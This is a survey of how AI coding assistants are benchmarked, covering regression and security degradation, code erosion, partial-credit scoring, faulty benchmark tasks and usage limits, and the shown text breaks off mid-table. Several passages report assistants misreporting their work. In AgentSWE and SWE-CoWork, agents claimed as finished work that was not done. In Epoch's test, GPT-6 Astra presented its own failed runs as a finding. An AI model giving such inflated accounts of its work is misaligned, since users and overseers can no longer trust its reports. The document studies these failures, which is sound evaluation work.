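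Checking for regressions before accepting a change is still standard practice in software development, and nothing here is a reason to stop. To measure its benefit fairly, an evaluator could run the check with half of the tests, score the result with the other half, and add tests for each new request.

### When the old test is out of date

A test may fail after a revision because the user asked for different behaviour. Suppose the shop's developer wants dates in the export written as day, month, year instead of year, month, day. An assistant that does this correctly breaks every test that expects the old format. The evaluator has to retire those tests, or the assistant loses points for following instructions.

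In the 40-test example, suppose 3 of the 4 broken tests were out of date. Excluding those 3, 27 tests passed before the revision and 1 of them broke, so the break rate drops from 13% to about 4%. The pass rate after the revision rises from 34 of 40 (85%) to 34 of 37 (92%).

EvoCode-Bench tests only the requirements still in force after each turn. An evaluator can run earlier tests on a reference solution for the new turn to help find outdated ones. If a test fails, someone still has to decide whether the test is outdated or the reference solution has a bug.

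Ma and colleagues keep all the original tests throughout, which is reasonable because they ask the model to preserve existing behaviour. But their fixed request templates may create conflicts. For example, if a function counts the characters in a text, the right answer for "007" is 3. The third request is to convert numbers written as text, and a model that takes this literally turns "007" into 7 and counts one character. The researchers accept that some requests are less natural for certain problems, so the templates may have caused some of the conflicts they labelled.

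### SlopCodeBench and its three pass rates

In the tests above, someone else chose the program's design, or the program was too small to need one. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when an assistant has to build on its own early design decisions. It has 36 problems with 3 to 8 turns each, 196 turns in total. The assistant starts each problem with an empty workspace and extends its own code in later turns. Each specification describes only how the program behaves at the command line or a web interface, so the assistant chooses the internal structure. It never sees the tests, and each turn starts a new conversation, so its only record of earlier turns is the code.

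In one problem, the assistant writes a program that searches source code. In the first turn, the program only has to do text searches in Python files. Later turns add JavaScript and C++, searches by code structure, automatic corrections, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An assistant that wrote Python-specific logic everywhere in turn 1 has to rewrite much of it in turn 2 and again in turn 5.

After every turn, the harness runs several groups of tests, and the researchers report three pass rates for the same code. For Claude Opus 4.6, the results were:

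| Pass rate | Tests the code has to pass | Turns passed, of 196 | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Behaviour that the specification states or shows | 132 | 67.3 |
| Isolated | All tests for the current turn, including errors and edge cases | 41 | 20.9 |
| Strict | All tests for the current turn and every earlier turn | 19 | 9.7 |

Opus 4.6 succeeds two times out of three by the core rate but only one time in ten by the strict rate. Most of the difference comes from error and edge cases in the current turn, not from regressions. Opus 4.6 passed the core tests but missed one of these cases in 91 turns, while older tests account for only 22 more failures.

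Even those 22 aren't necessarily regressions. The harness runs every earlier test, whether or not the code has ever passed it. If the assistant misses an edge case in turn 1 and never fixes it, the matching test fails in every later turn too. The four-way count labels that test "still failing" because nothing has broken. That alone would lower the strict rate over successive turns, so the gap between the isolated and strict rates sets an upper limit on how many of these failures were regressions.

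None of the 15 models that Orlanski and colleagues tested passed every turn of any problem under the strict rule. GPT 5.5 did best, passing 14.8% of turns. Newer models are only slightly better. GPT 6 Astra, which had the best strict rate on Snorkel AI's leaderboard in November 2026, passed only three more turns than GPT 5.5. The gaps between the core, isolated and strict rates also remain wide. Opus 5.5 had the highest core rate, 74.0%, but an isolated rate of 29.6% and a strict rate of 14.3%.

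Small differences on this leaderboard mean little. Snorkel AI listed Opus 4.6 with a core rate of 65.3% in June 2026 and 67.3% by November, with the same harness version and cost, apparently because the scoring of the same run had changed.

### Erosion and verbosity

Code can pass its tests and still become harder to change. Orlanski and colleagues measure two kinds of decline. Structural erosion is the concentration of a program's logic in a few complicated functions. They first give each function f a weight:

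mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

SLOC(f) is the number of lines of source code in the function. CC(f) is its cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent routes through the code. A function without branches has a complexity of 1, and each "if" or loop adds at least 1. Erosion is then the share of the total mass that lies in functions with a complexity above 10:

erosion = mass of functions with CC > 10 / mass of all functions

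For example, suppose a program has three functions. One has a complexity of 16 and 100 lines, so its mass is 16 × √100 = 160. The other two each have a complexity of 4 and 25 lines, so each has a mass of 4 × √25 = 20. Erosion is 160/200, or 0.80.

Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

verbosity = lines flagged as wasteful or as duplicates / all lines

An automatic search for 137 patterns flags wasteful lines, such as a loop that copies a list when a built-in function would do. A line that is both wasteful and duplicated counts once.

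Erosion rose during a problem in 77% of the runs, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. In one problem, the main function Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight turns, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The model first used a standard library to read command-line options, but by the end it had replaced the library with a hand-written loop that repeated nearly the same pair of branches for seven options.

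For comparison, the researchers measured 473 Python projects on GitHub, from hobby projects to well-known frameworks, and up to 30 commits from the history of each.

| | Erosion | Verbosity | Rise in erosion per step | Rise in verbosity per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.0264 | 0.0144 |
| GitHub projects | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.0053 | 0.0022 |

The assistants' code was 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as the projects' code. This holds at every level of popularity, from projects with under 100 GitHub stars to those with over 10,000. The difference in how fast erosion and verbosity change per step is harder to interpret, because an assistant's step adds a whole set of features to a young program, while a step in a project's history covers the changes between two sampled commits, often in mature code where one change hardly moves an average. Developers solving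 the same 36 problems would be a better comparison, but the study didn't include any.

Asking for cleaner code helped with the level. One prompt told the assistants to avoid wasteful patterns and oversized functions, and another to plan first and tidy up afterwards.

| Model | Prompt | Erosion | Verbosity | Strict pass rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | Standard | 0.64 | 0.46 | 11.2 |
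| | Avoid slop | 0.42 | 0.31 | 11.2 |
| | Plan first | 0.55 | 0.40 | 8.2 |
| GPT 5.4 | Standard | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7 |
| | Avoid slop | 0.28 | 0.24 | 9.2 |
| | Plan first | 0.39 | 0.30 | 9.7 |
| GPT 5.5 | Standard | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8 |
| | Avoid slop | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2 |
| | Plan first | 0.29 | 0.25 | 8.2 |

With the prompt against slop, GPT 5.5's erosion fell by more than half, to a level close to or below that of typical human projects. In most cases the code still got worse from turn to turn, though it started out better. GPT 5.4 with the same prompt was the exception.

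Cleaner code did not pass more tests, and neither prompt raised the strict rate of any of these three models. GPT 5.5 passed 29 turns under the strict rule with the standard prompt and 18 with the prompt against slop, though part of that drop could be chance because each setting was run only once.

Erosion describes the code's structure, but it may not lead to bugs. In this benchmark, the correlation between a program's erosion and its pass rate in the next turn was −0.018, which is practically zero. Line count was a better predictor, at −0.212. Erosion may still matter to people who read and maintain the code, or over histories much longer than eight turns.

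The leaderboard suggests that newer models have improved more on verbosity than on erosion. GPT 6 Astra at its highest effort setting has a verbosity of 0.158 and an erosion of 0.559. But the page also lists 83% of Astra's lines as matching a wasteful pattern. That figure and the verbosity score can't both be right if verbosity counts all such lines, as the page defines it. The newer verbosity figures are uncertain until this is cleared up.

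### Security flaws

A revision can remove a security protection without failing any ordinary test, because most tests check what the program does for well-behaved users. Researchers look for such damage with static scanners, which search code for known dangerous patterns without running it, or with security tests, which run the code as an attacker might use it.

In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) began with ten C and Java programs in which scanners and expert reviewers had found no flaws. GPT-4o then revised each program ten times in a row under each of four kinds of instruction, and nobody reviewed the code between rounds.

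| Instruction | Flaws found | Of which critical |
|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 | 29 |
| Improve performance | 124 | 37 |
| "Improve" the code, without details | 67 | 14 |
| Improve security | 38 | 7 |

Programs averaged 2.1 flaws after the first revision and 6.2 over the last three. Critical flaws increased by 37.6% over five rounds. In one case, GPT-4o was asked to speed up a memory-management function, and its first revision removed the check that keeps the program from writing outside its allotted space. GPT-4o added flaws even when asked to improve security, often by replacing standard encryption functions with its own.

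Datta, Aljohani and Do (2025), in *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion*, found the opposite. Five open models, the largest with 34 billion parameters, wrote code for 1,404 requests in eight programming languages. A scanner checked each program, and the model got the scanner's findings and revised its code, three times over. The share of programs without a detected flaw rose from 70.7% to 79.4%. Datta and colleagues count the changes in each round with a version of the four-way count:

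- Repair = programs that went from insecure to secure / all programs
- Regression = programs that went from secure to insecure / all programs
- Net gain = repair − regression

Regressions reached only about 1% to 2% in the last round. The first round added 6.0 of the 8.7 points of net gain.

Shukla and colleagues started with clean programs, so the number of flaws could only stay the same or rise. In the other study, about 30% of the programs were insecure at the start, so the number could also fall, and the feedback named the kind of flaw. Asking a model to fix a named flaw is also very different from asking it for more features or more speed.

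The improvement in the second study has the same weakness as the verification gate, because the scanner that gave the feedback also determined the score. Datta and colleagues did not test whether the revised programs still worked, so a model could have removed a flaw by removing the feature that contained it.

In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o revised programs in 96 chains of ten revisions each. In 43.7% of the chains, the final version had more detected flaws than the original. With explicit instructions to make the code more secure, the figure was still 28.6%. When a scanner rejected any revision that added a detectable flaw, damage that matched none of the scanner's patterns, such as a deleted input check, rose from 12.5% of chains to 20.8%.

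They conclude that a scanner can create false security, which is plausible, but the evidence that it increased hidden damage is weak. Even if the percentages refer to all 96 chains, the difference is eight chains, and a language model judged which ones had hidden damage. It is safer to conclude that the scanner didn't reduce the damage. Chen, Bian and colleagues reduced the rate to 2.1% by having the harness identify security-related functions and checks in advance and reject any revision that removed or weakened them. The harness also ran ordinary tests and limited how much the program could grow or shrink in a single revision.

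Security tests that run the code catch some flaws that a scanner misses. Rawal, Chiang and colleagues (2025) used such tests in *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation*, which covers 792 programming requests. They also rewrote each request as three different three-turn sessions. The user adds functionality step by step in an expansion session, changes earlier instructions in an editing session, and asks for a cleaner structure in a refactoring session. The final program has to do the same job in every version.

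| Model | Form | Correct and secure (%) | Correct but insecure (%) | Insecure share of correct programs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | One request | 51.9 | 12.7 | 20 |
| | Expansion | 30.8 | 14.7 | 32 |
| | Editing | 41.7 | 13.5 | 24 |
| | Refactoring | 47.7 | 11.1 | 19 |
| GPT-5 | One request | 51.4 | 10.9 | 17 |
| | Expansion | 34.9 | 11.9 | 25 |
| | Editing | 40.0 | 14.1 | 26 |
| | Refactoring | 44.3 | 10.5 | 19 |

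Most of the fall in the "correct and secure" column comes from programs that no longer worked at all. The last column, calculated from the other two, measures security among working programs only. After an expansion session, about a third of Opus 4's working programs were insecure, compared with a fifth after a single request. Refactoring made little difference. In expansion sessions, the harness joined the code from all three turns before testing it, which may have caused some of the failures.

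Longer conversations alone don't explain the fall. When Rawal and colleagues replaced the first two turns with unrelated programming requests, o4-mini produced correct and secure code 58.0% of the time, about the same as with a single request (56.8%). In expansion sessions on the same problems, the rate was 38.7%. These tests run only on the final program, so they don't show whether a flaw was there from the first turn or a revision introduced it.

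Many coding tools have the model send only the lines to change instead of the whole program. In editing sessions, this also lowered GPT-4o's rate of correct and secure programs from 40.1% to 29.1% and raised its rate of working but insecure ones from 16.0% to 19.8%. All six models tested this way got worse on both measures, though o3 worsened by only about two points on each.

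## Why "90% complete" can mean different things

Developers often say that an AI assistant does most of a task and leaves them the hard part. Addy Osmani, a software engineer who writes about these tools, gave this complaint its best-known name. *The 70% Problem*, a page on Osmani's website, describes an assistant that writes a first draft in seconds. The draft looks good and may pass a few basic tests. Then the developer reaches the other 30%, where a function receives no value instead of an empty list, a bug appears only under heavy load, or plausible code contains a security hole. As the tools improved, Osmani later wrote of an "80% problem".

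Both figures come from a practitioner's observation. The page includes no sample of projects and doesn't define what the 70% is a share of. Osmani also writes that the last 30% takes longer than the first 70%, but almost any remainder would take longer when the first part takes seconds. A more useful measure is how much work is left compared with what a developer would have needed alone. Most published percentages measure other things.

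### What the percentage counts

In the invented shop session, turn 3 ended with working refunds and an export that crashed on months without orders. An evaluator could describe that code with any of these figures:

| What the evaluator counts | Result | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for the newest request | 2 of 2 | 100 |
| All tests | 25 of 26 | 96 |
| Weighted goals: ordinary months 50, refunds 40, empty months 10 | 90 of 100 | 90 |
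| Tests for everything the developer asked for | 5 of 6 | 83 |
| Requests met in full (export, dates, refunds) | 2 of 3 | 67 |
| Turns that ended with every test passing | 1 of 3 | 33 |
| Tasks completed | 0 of 1 | 0 |

The shop and the goal weights are both invented, and another evaluator might give the empty months 30 points rather than 10. Some studies of real sessions instead measure the share of the assistant's code that users keep.

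Most of the 96% comes from tests that passed before the assistant started. Twenty of the 26 tests check old features, so an assistant that changed nothing would score 77%. On a SWE-bench task with one test for the bug and 51 for existing behaviour, making no changes would score 98%.

*SWEeper-Bench* (2026), in which agents look for bugs in interactive software, reports the two kinds of test separately. Its 15 agents kept the working features intact in 97.5% to 100% of tasks. The best agent, Grok 4.6 running in the coding tool Cursor, passed the test for the bug itself in only 59.0%, which is also its overall score because the benchmark requires both. Averaging the two results would have raised that score to almost 80% and given about 50% to an agent that did nothing.

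Weights can change how two assistants rank as well as their scores. *ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on building or finishing 20 whole programs. Weighted tests make up 80% of the final score, and the other 20% comes from a code review, done mostly by a language model, that checks for forbidden libraries, cheating and other broken rules. On the harder problems, Gemini 3 Pro in Google's command-line tool scored 35.5 out of 100 on the tests but 94.2 on the review, which raised its final score to 47.3.

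With the coding agent Augment, GPT-5 scored 72.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70.1. GPT-5 did better on the tests and Sonnet did better on the review, so Sonnet would have won if the review had counted for more than about a third of the score. These models are from 2025, but the weights can decide the ranking in any composite score. The best final score in the study was 77.9, while the acceptance rate across all agents was 27.4%.

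The assistant's own report is the weakest basis for a percentage. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding assistants built other AI agents to a written requirement, and both the builders and the agents they delivered claimed to have completed work that their own records showed they had not. Asking an assistant to check the work may not help much, because *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* found that agents reviewing code could barely tell correct code from incorrect code.

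### From 90% of the tests to finished tasks

Suppose two assistants each attempt ten tasks with ten tests per task. The first passes nine tests on every task. The second passes every test on nine tasks and none on the tenth.

| | Tests passed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| First assistant | 90 of 100 | 0 of 10 |
| Second assistant | 90 of 100 | 9 of 10 |

Both score 90%. The second assistant leaves one task to redo, while the first leaves ten that someone has to open, diagnose and repair.

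These two cases are the extremes. If every task has n requirements and an assistant meets an average share p of them, then the share of tasks it completes, C, has to satisfy

1 − n(1 − p) ≤ C ≤ p

The upper limit holds because completed tasks alone add C to the average. The lower limit holds because every unfinished task misses at least one of its n requirements. With ten requirements per task and an average of 90%, C can be anything from 0% to 90%. With an average of 99%, C must be between 90% and 99%, so a very high average does limit how many tasks can be unfinished, provided each task has few requirements.

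Between the limits, the share of tasks completed depends on how the failures are spread across tasks. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and the assistant has an independent 90% chance of meeting each. It meets 18 on average but completes the whole task only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). To complete 90% of such tasks, it would have to meet each requirement about 99.5% of the time.

Real failures tend to occur together. A program that doesn't start fails every test, and misreading one sentence in the request can make the assistant miss several requirements. If all 20 requirements were always met or missed together, the assistant would complete 90% of its tasks. Failures also cluster, though less strongly, when some tasks are harder than others. Suppose the assistant meets 99% of the requirements in half of the tasks and 81% in the other half, which is still 90% on average. It then completes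 about 82% of the easier tasks and 1.5% of the harder ones, or 42% overall. So an assistant that meets 90% of requirements on average could complete 12%, 42% or 90% of its tasks.

### SWE-CoWork

SWE-CoWork, a benchmark from November 2026, showed one of the widest gaps between tests passed and work completed. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a team led by Xinping Lei used it to test 11 models as employees of a simulated software company. The benchmark has 101 assignments, each in a different code repository. Each assignment comes with 26 simulated colleagues who hold scattered and sometimes conflicting requirements, and the agent has to ask the right colleagues.

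Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra did best, passing about 63% of the target tests. These tests fail before the change and should pass after it, so doing nothing would score zero and the 63% reflects real work. Yet the two models completed fewer than 8% of the assignments, or at most eight of the 101.

Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleagues but obtained only 64% of the requirements those colleagues held. It never asked some questions. The agents also left some requirements unfinished after hearing about them, and 31% of the requirements they reported as finished failed their tests.

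Missing information explains only part of this. When GPT-6 Astra and another model, Seed Evolving, got the complete requirements at the start, their test scores rose by about 16 percentage points, but they completed no more assignments. This is a little surprising, because if each assignment had six independent requirements, raising the pass rate on each from 63% to 79% would raise the completion rate from about 6% to about 24%. Since completion didn't rise, nearly every assignment must have contained something that the agents got wrong even when they knew what to do. The researchers attribute the failures to the whole process of collecting requirements, reconciling them, writing the code and checking it. The company was also simulated, and an agent might find colleagues at a real one more or less helpful.

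Faisal reports a smaller gap from the payments company Stripe, which tested agents on connecting software to its payment system. The average score was 78.1%, and 29.4% of runs passed every required check. If each run had five independent checks, each with a 78.1% chance of passing, about 29.1% of runs would pass all five.

### When the missing part holds most of the work

Counting requirements gives each one equal weight, even though some can take much more work than others. Suppose nine of ten requirements would each take a developer ten minutes and the tenth would take three hours. An assistant that meets only the first nine has met 90% of the requirements but done a third of the work.

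METR's *Research Update* from August 2025 estimated the remaining work in minutes. It used 18 issues from two large open-source projects, 15 of them from a JavaScript library with 8 million lines of code. The projects' developers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours for each issue, averaging 1.3 hours. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet then attempted the same issues, and its code passed all of the developers' tests in 38% of runs, give or take 19 points.

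The researchers also reviewed 15 of the patches by hand, and none was fit to merge. The table shows the share with each kind of problem.

| Problem | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
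| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Every patch had at least three of the five problems. Whether a patch passed the tests was little guide to which of the last four problems it had, though this evidence is weak because the right-hand column covers only four patches.

METR estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to make a patch fit to merge, or 26 minutes if it had already passed the tests. The 11 patches that failed must have needed about 48 minutes on average, so the difference between passing and failing was about 22 minutes of work. The patches that passed still needed a third of the original developers' average time, and all 15 needed just over half on average. The merge rate was zero, but most of these patches would probably have saved someone time.

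These estimates are very rough. The reviewers compared each patch with the human solution and judged how long the repair would take. Nobody timed an actual repair, and the reviewers hadn't written the human solutions themselves. Both projects are mature and require documentation and thorough tests, which a small internal tool may not need. The agent also had only basic tools, and its model is now far out of date. In METR's later study, however, the projects' own maintainers would also have rejected many patches that had passed.

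Even so, minutes of repair are more useful than a percentage to a developer who has to finish the job. They put a missing comment and a wrong design on the same scale, and the developer can compare the total with the time it would take to write the code alone. A fair total includes finding the fault, which can take longer than repairing it. The drawbacks are that people have to do the work, someone who knows the project will be faster than a stranger, and the figure changes when the assistant makes the repairs. If one more message finishes the last 10%, the developer only has to write it and check the result. A test that stops at the first answer doesn't distinguish this case from one where the developer has to start again.

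### Epoch AI's standard for employees

Epoch AI has tested models on tasks from its own work, mostly outside programming, such as designing graphics and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) judged the results by the standards they apply to employees. The October test covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting an average of 65% of the items on the grading lists. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

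Hong and colleagues call a score of 65% "still a failed task" and warn against reading it as 65% of the way to automation. The models may have met the easier items, and some items matter only if others are right. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A grader could give it credit for running the experiment and writing it up, even though the main conclusion was wrong.

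In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, so a count of finished tasks would give all six a zero. Only the partial scores show that Fable 5.2 came considerably closer than GPT-6.2 Astra.

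The result also depends on whose standard the work has to meet. On one task, the analysis of a data centre, two Claude models reached the level that Epoch expects of a contractor. The choice of tasks also keeps the number completed low. Before the October test, Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers drop each task once a model can do it, the number completed will stay at zero however much the models improve.

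### FrontierCode and the merge standard

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, tries to measure whether a project's maintainers would accept an assistant's code. Its *Introducing FrontierCode* explains that more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each. The developers also defined "mergeable" for their own projects. Their criteria cover correctness, the quality of the assistant's tests, style, the project's conventions, and whether the change stays within what the user asked for.

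Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) combines these criteria in two steps. Some are blocking, and a solution that fails any of them scores zero. Otherwise, it gets a weighted score based on the whole list. If the crash on empty months were a blocking fault, the shop code that earned 90 weighted points above would score zero. After fixing the crash, the assistant could still lose points for untidy code or thin documentation.

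A model's overall score can therefore differ from the share of its solutions that are fit to merge. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%. Because no solution can score more than 100%, at least 45.5% of its solutions must have passed every blocking criterion. At most 45.5% can have met every criterion on the list.

The new version added what Cognition calls thoroughness criteria, which cover things the request doesn't mention but a careful developer would infer from it and the existing code. For example, a user might report a bug in one part of a program when the same bug exists in a similar part nearby. A solution that repairs only the first part does what the user literally asked but fails the criterion. The reference solutions also change 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in version 1.1.

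| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 (%) | FrontierCode 2.0 (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 | 45.5 | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 42.8 | −10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0 | 23.9 | −26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6 | 28.6 | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5 | 26.3 | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0 | 24.3 | −22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2 | 17.7 | −26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9 | 19.3 | −24.6 |

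The models are the same in both columns, so the lower scores come from the harder tasks and stricter grading. The gap between the best and worst scores grew from about 11 points to 28, and SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the new version.

Cognition sells a coding agent and also runs the test, which is one reason for caution. Epoch AI, which reviews other organisations' benchmarks, rated the previous version "Not enough info" on its page *FrontierCode 1.1*.

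*sudo L7* (2026) applies an even broader standard. It judges assistants as staff engineers, meaning senior developers who take responsibility for a problem instead of being handed a well-defined one. An attempt has to meet every required criterion, and more than half of them concern something other than whether the code works, so an assistant can fail for not mentioning a risk or for overstating one result. The strongest assistants pass about half of their attempts.

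### What faulty tests do to a percentage

All of this assumes that the checks are right. Suppose one of ten tests calls a function by a name that isn't in the request. Nobody could guess the name, so a perfect solution passes nine tests. It scores zero under an all-or-nothing rule and 90% with partial credit, so "90% complete" can describe finished work. The best possible score on a benchmark can therefore be well below 100%. In SWE-Together, the original developers' patches passed only 78% of the time.

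Thin tests have the opposite effect. If the shop's tests didn't include a month without orders, the crash would go unnoticed and the code would score 100% after turn 3.

OpenAI found both kinds of fault in SWE-bench Pro in 2026. An automatic filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. They judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Separately, five experienced engineers examined each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between these two figures. It may be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

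The faults were of four kinds:

- Strict tests demand details that the request doesn't mention, and so reject correct code.
- Incomplete requests leave out requirements that the tests enforce.
- Misleading requests point the assistant towards the wrong behaviour.
- Thin tests don't cover the whole request, and so accept incomplete code.

The first three lower scores, and the last raises them. The two reviews differed most over thin tests, which make tasks too easy to pass. For 9.4% of all tasks, thin tests were the label the engineers chose most often. In their review, the AI agents gave that label to 4.1%.

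The best models' pass rate on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, an assistant that solved every sound task and no broken one would score 70%. A model that scored 80.3% would therefore have passed at least a third of the broken tasks too. It may have passed tests that checked too little with incomplete code, guessed what an overly strict test required, or reproduced the human solution from its training data.

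Its success rate on the sound tasks is therefore uncertain. Let s be that rate and b its rate on the broken tasks:

0.7 × s + 0.3 × b = 0.803

If the model passed every broken task, s would be about 72%, but if it passed only a third of them, s would be close to 100%. With this much uncertainty, a difference of a few points between two models near 80% may be due more to how they handle broken tasks than to how well they program.

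Human code isn't a perfect standard either. In 80% of the FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project accepted, because reviewers kept finding edge cases that the original change had missed. In one task, an AI agent auditing the benchmark found a security hole in the project's code.

### The cases for partial credit and all-or-nothing scores

Partial credit shows progress that a count of finished tasks can't. If an assistant goes from meeting two of 20 requirements to meeting 18, its completion rate stays at zero, but the developer has far less left to do. Researchers need to see that change to know whether a new training method is working. Partial credit also helps compare models on a small benchmark. With 101 assignments and a completion rate below 8%, a handful of lucky or unlucky results can change the ranking, but each assignment has many tests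 that can show differences between models. Partial credit also means that one faulty test lowers a good solution's score by a few points instead of failing the whole task.

An assistant can earn most of the partial credit on a task from its easy parts. If a checklist gives a missing access check the same weight as a misspelled label, dangerous code will score highly. The average score can also be high even when none of the code is ready to use. A shop can't take payments with software that passes 78% of the checks. If nobody will review the code, only an all-or-nothing score describes what the user gets.

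All-or-nothing scores depend on how many checks there are. An assistant that meets each requirement 95% of the time, independently, completes 77% of tasks with five requirements and 36% of tasks with 20. Two such scores from different benchmarks are therefore hard to compare, even if every check in both is correct. The scores also depend on which checks are required. Claude Opus 4.6 passed between 9.7% and 67.3% of turns in SlopCodeBench, depending on which of the benchmark's three rules for passing was applied to the same code.

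Blocking criteria are a reasonable compromise, because an assistant can't make up for a serious fault with good work elsewhere, while a small fault lowers the score only slightly. But someone has to decide which faults are serious, and maintainers of different projects will probably disagree.

Evaluators can report more than one score. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026), which tests two agents working on the same project, reports both how often they meet every condition and what share of the conditions they meet. *sudo L7* stores the verdict on each criterion separately, so others can score the same attempts under different rules. With records like these, a reader who cares only about working code could leave out the communication criteria, and one who plans to run an assistant unattended could require every criterion to be met.

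### What a reader needs to compare two percentages

Two results of 90% are comparable only if the evaluators counted the same thing on similar work. To find out whether they did, a reader needs these facts:

- **What the evaluator counted and left out.** A share of tests, goals or tasks can't stand in for one of the others. Dropping the tasks that models already solve, or the ones that crash, also changes the result.
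- **The lowest and highest realistic scores.** The unchanged project gives the first and a known good solution gives the second. If they are 77% and 96%, a score of 90% is about two thirds of the way up.
- **The share of tasks completed, and the number of checks per task.** Together with the average, these show whether the failures are spread thinly over everything or concentrated in a few tasks.
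- **The rule for serious faults.** A security hole may cost one point in one test and the whole task in another.
- **Who judged the work.** Automatic tests, a language model, an employer and a project's maintainer can reach different verdicts on the same code. If the judge was the assistant itself, the figure has little value.
- **How much help the assistant had.** Passing 90% in one attempt is a better result than passing 90% after ten turns of hints or in the best of eight attempts.
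- **The time a person needs to finish the work.** If one assistant's missing 10% takes five minutes and another's takes a day, this matters more to the developer than any of the other facts.

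## How usage limits, waiting time and cost change the result

How much work an assistant leaves unfinished also depends on when it has to stop. An assistant that needs four messages to fix a bug is little help today if the developer reaches their plan's usage limit after three. Evaluators usually pay for each token and choose their own limits, while subscribers work under limits that the provider sets and can change.

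### Four kinds of limit

Developers call all of the following "limits", but they affect an unfinished session differently.

| Limit | What it caps | What happens to an unfinished session |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription quota | Total use over several hours, a week or a month | Work stops until the quota resets or the user pays for more |
| Rate limit | Requests in a short period | The harness waits and tries again, so there is usually only a delay |
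| Benchmark limit | Time, tokens, steps or turns for one task | The harness stops the assistant and grades the code as it stands, or records a failure |
| Context window | Text the model can take in at once | The harness summarises the earlier conversation and the session continues with less detail |

Claude Code retries after a temporary failure up to ten times, with increasingly long pauses, before it shows an error. Anthropic says errors from an overloaded server don't count against the user's quota. If the connection breaks after the model has already requested a command, Claude Code keeps what it has received and continues from there, because restarting the response could run the command twice.

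Reaching one limit can bring another closer. Anthropic warns that conversations long enough to need automatic summaries use up more of the quota.

Users can also set a limit themselves. GitHub's *Set AI credit session limits in Copilot CLI and SDK* (2026) announced a cap on what its command-line assistant can spend in one session. According to GitHub, a user who reaches the cap in an interactive session can raise it and continue from the same point. If a script started the session, the run ends at the cap and the result is incomplete.

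### Counting sessions that hit a limit

Suppose an evaluator runs 100 sessions. The assistant succeeds in 60, finishes but fails in 20, and runs out of quota in the other 20. If the interrupted sessions continued after the quota reset, 10 of them would succeed.

| Treatment of the 20 interrupted sessions | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failed | 60/100 | 60% |
| Drop them | 60/80 | 75% |
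| Resume them later | 70/100 | 70% |

Dropping the interrupted sessions gives the highest figure because they were harder than the rest. Interrupted sessions are likely to be harder in practice too, since difficult tasks take more turns and use more of the quota.

An exhausted quota is a failure if the question is whether a subscriber can get a fix today, but the session should continue if the question is what the assistant can do eventually. A server outage is not evidence about the assistant's ability, so it makes sense to run that session again. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) reviewed 164 scholarly works and records from practitioners, and concluded that many apparent model failures start elsewhere in the system. Recording why each session ended at least lets evaluators separate these cases.

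A resumed session may also go worse than an uninterrupted one. *Switch-SWE* (2026) had coding agents leave a task unfinished, work on others from the same repository and then return to it. All seven configurations completed fewer tasks when interrupted than when working without a break, and at higher cost. Some agents confused the requirements of different tasks or lost track of where they had stopped. An agent that only waits for a quota to reset has no other task to confuse with its own, so the loss is probably smaller.

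### An example with a quota of 20 units

Suppose two assistants try to fix the same fault, and the developer has 20 units of quota. Assistant A uses 10 units per turn and fixes the fault with probability 0.6. Assistant B uses 4 units and fixes it with probability 0.4. With a quota Q, a cost per turn c and a probability p of success per turn, the chance of a fix is

1 − (1 − p)^n, where n = Q/c, rounded down

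| | Turns within the quota | Fixed within the quota | Fixed within five turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 2 | 84% | 99% |
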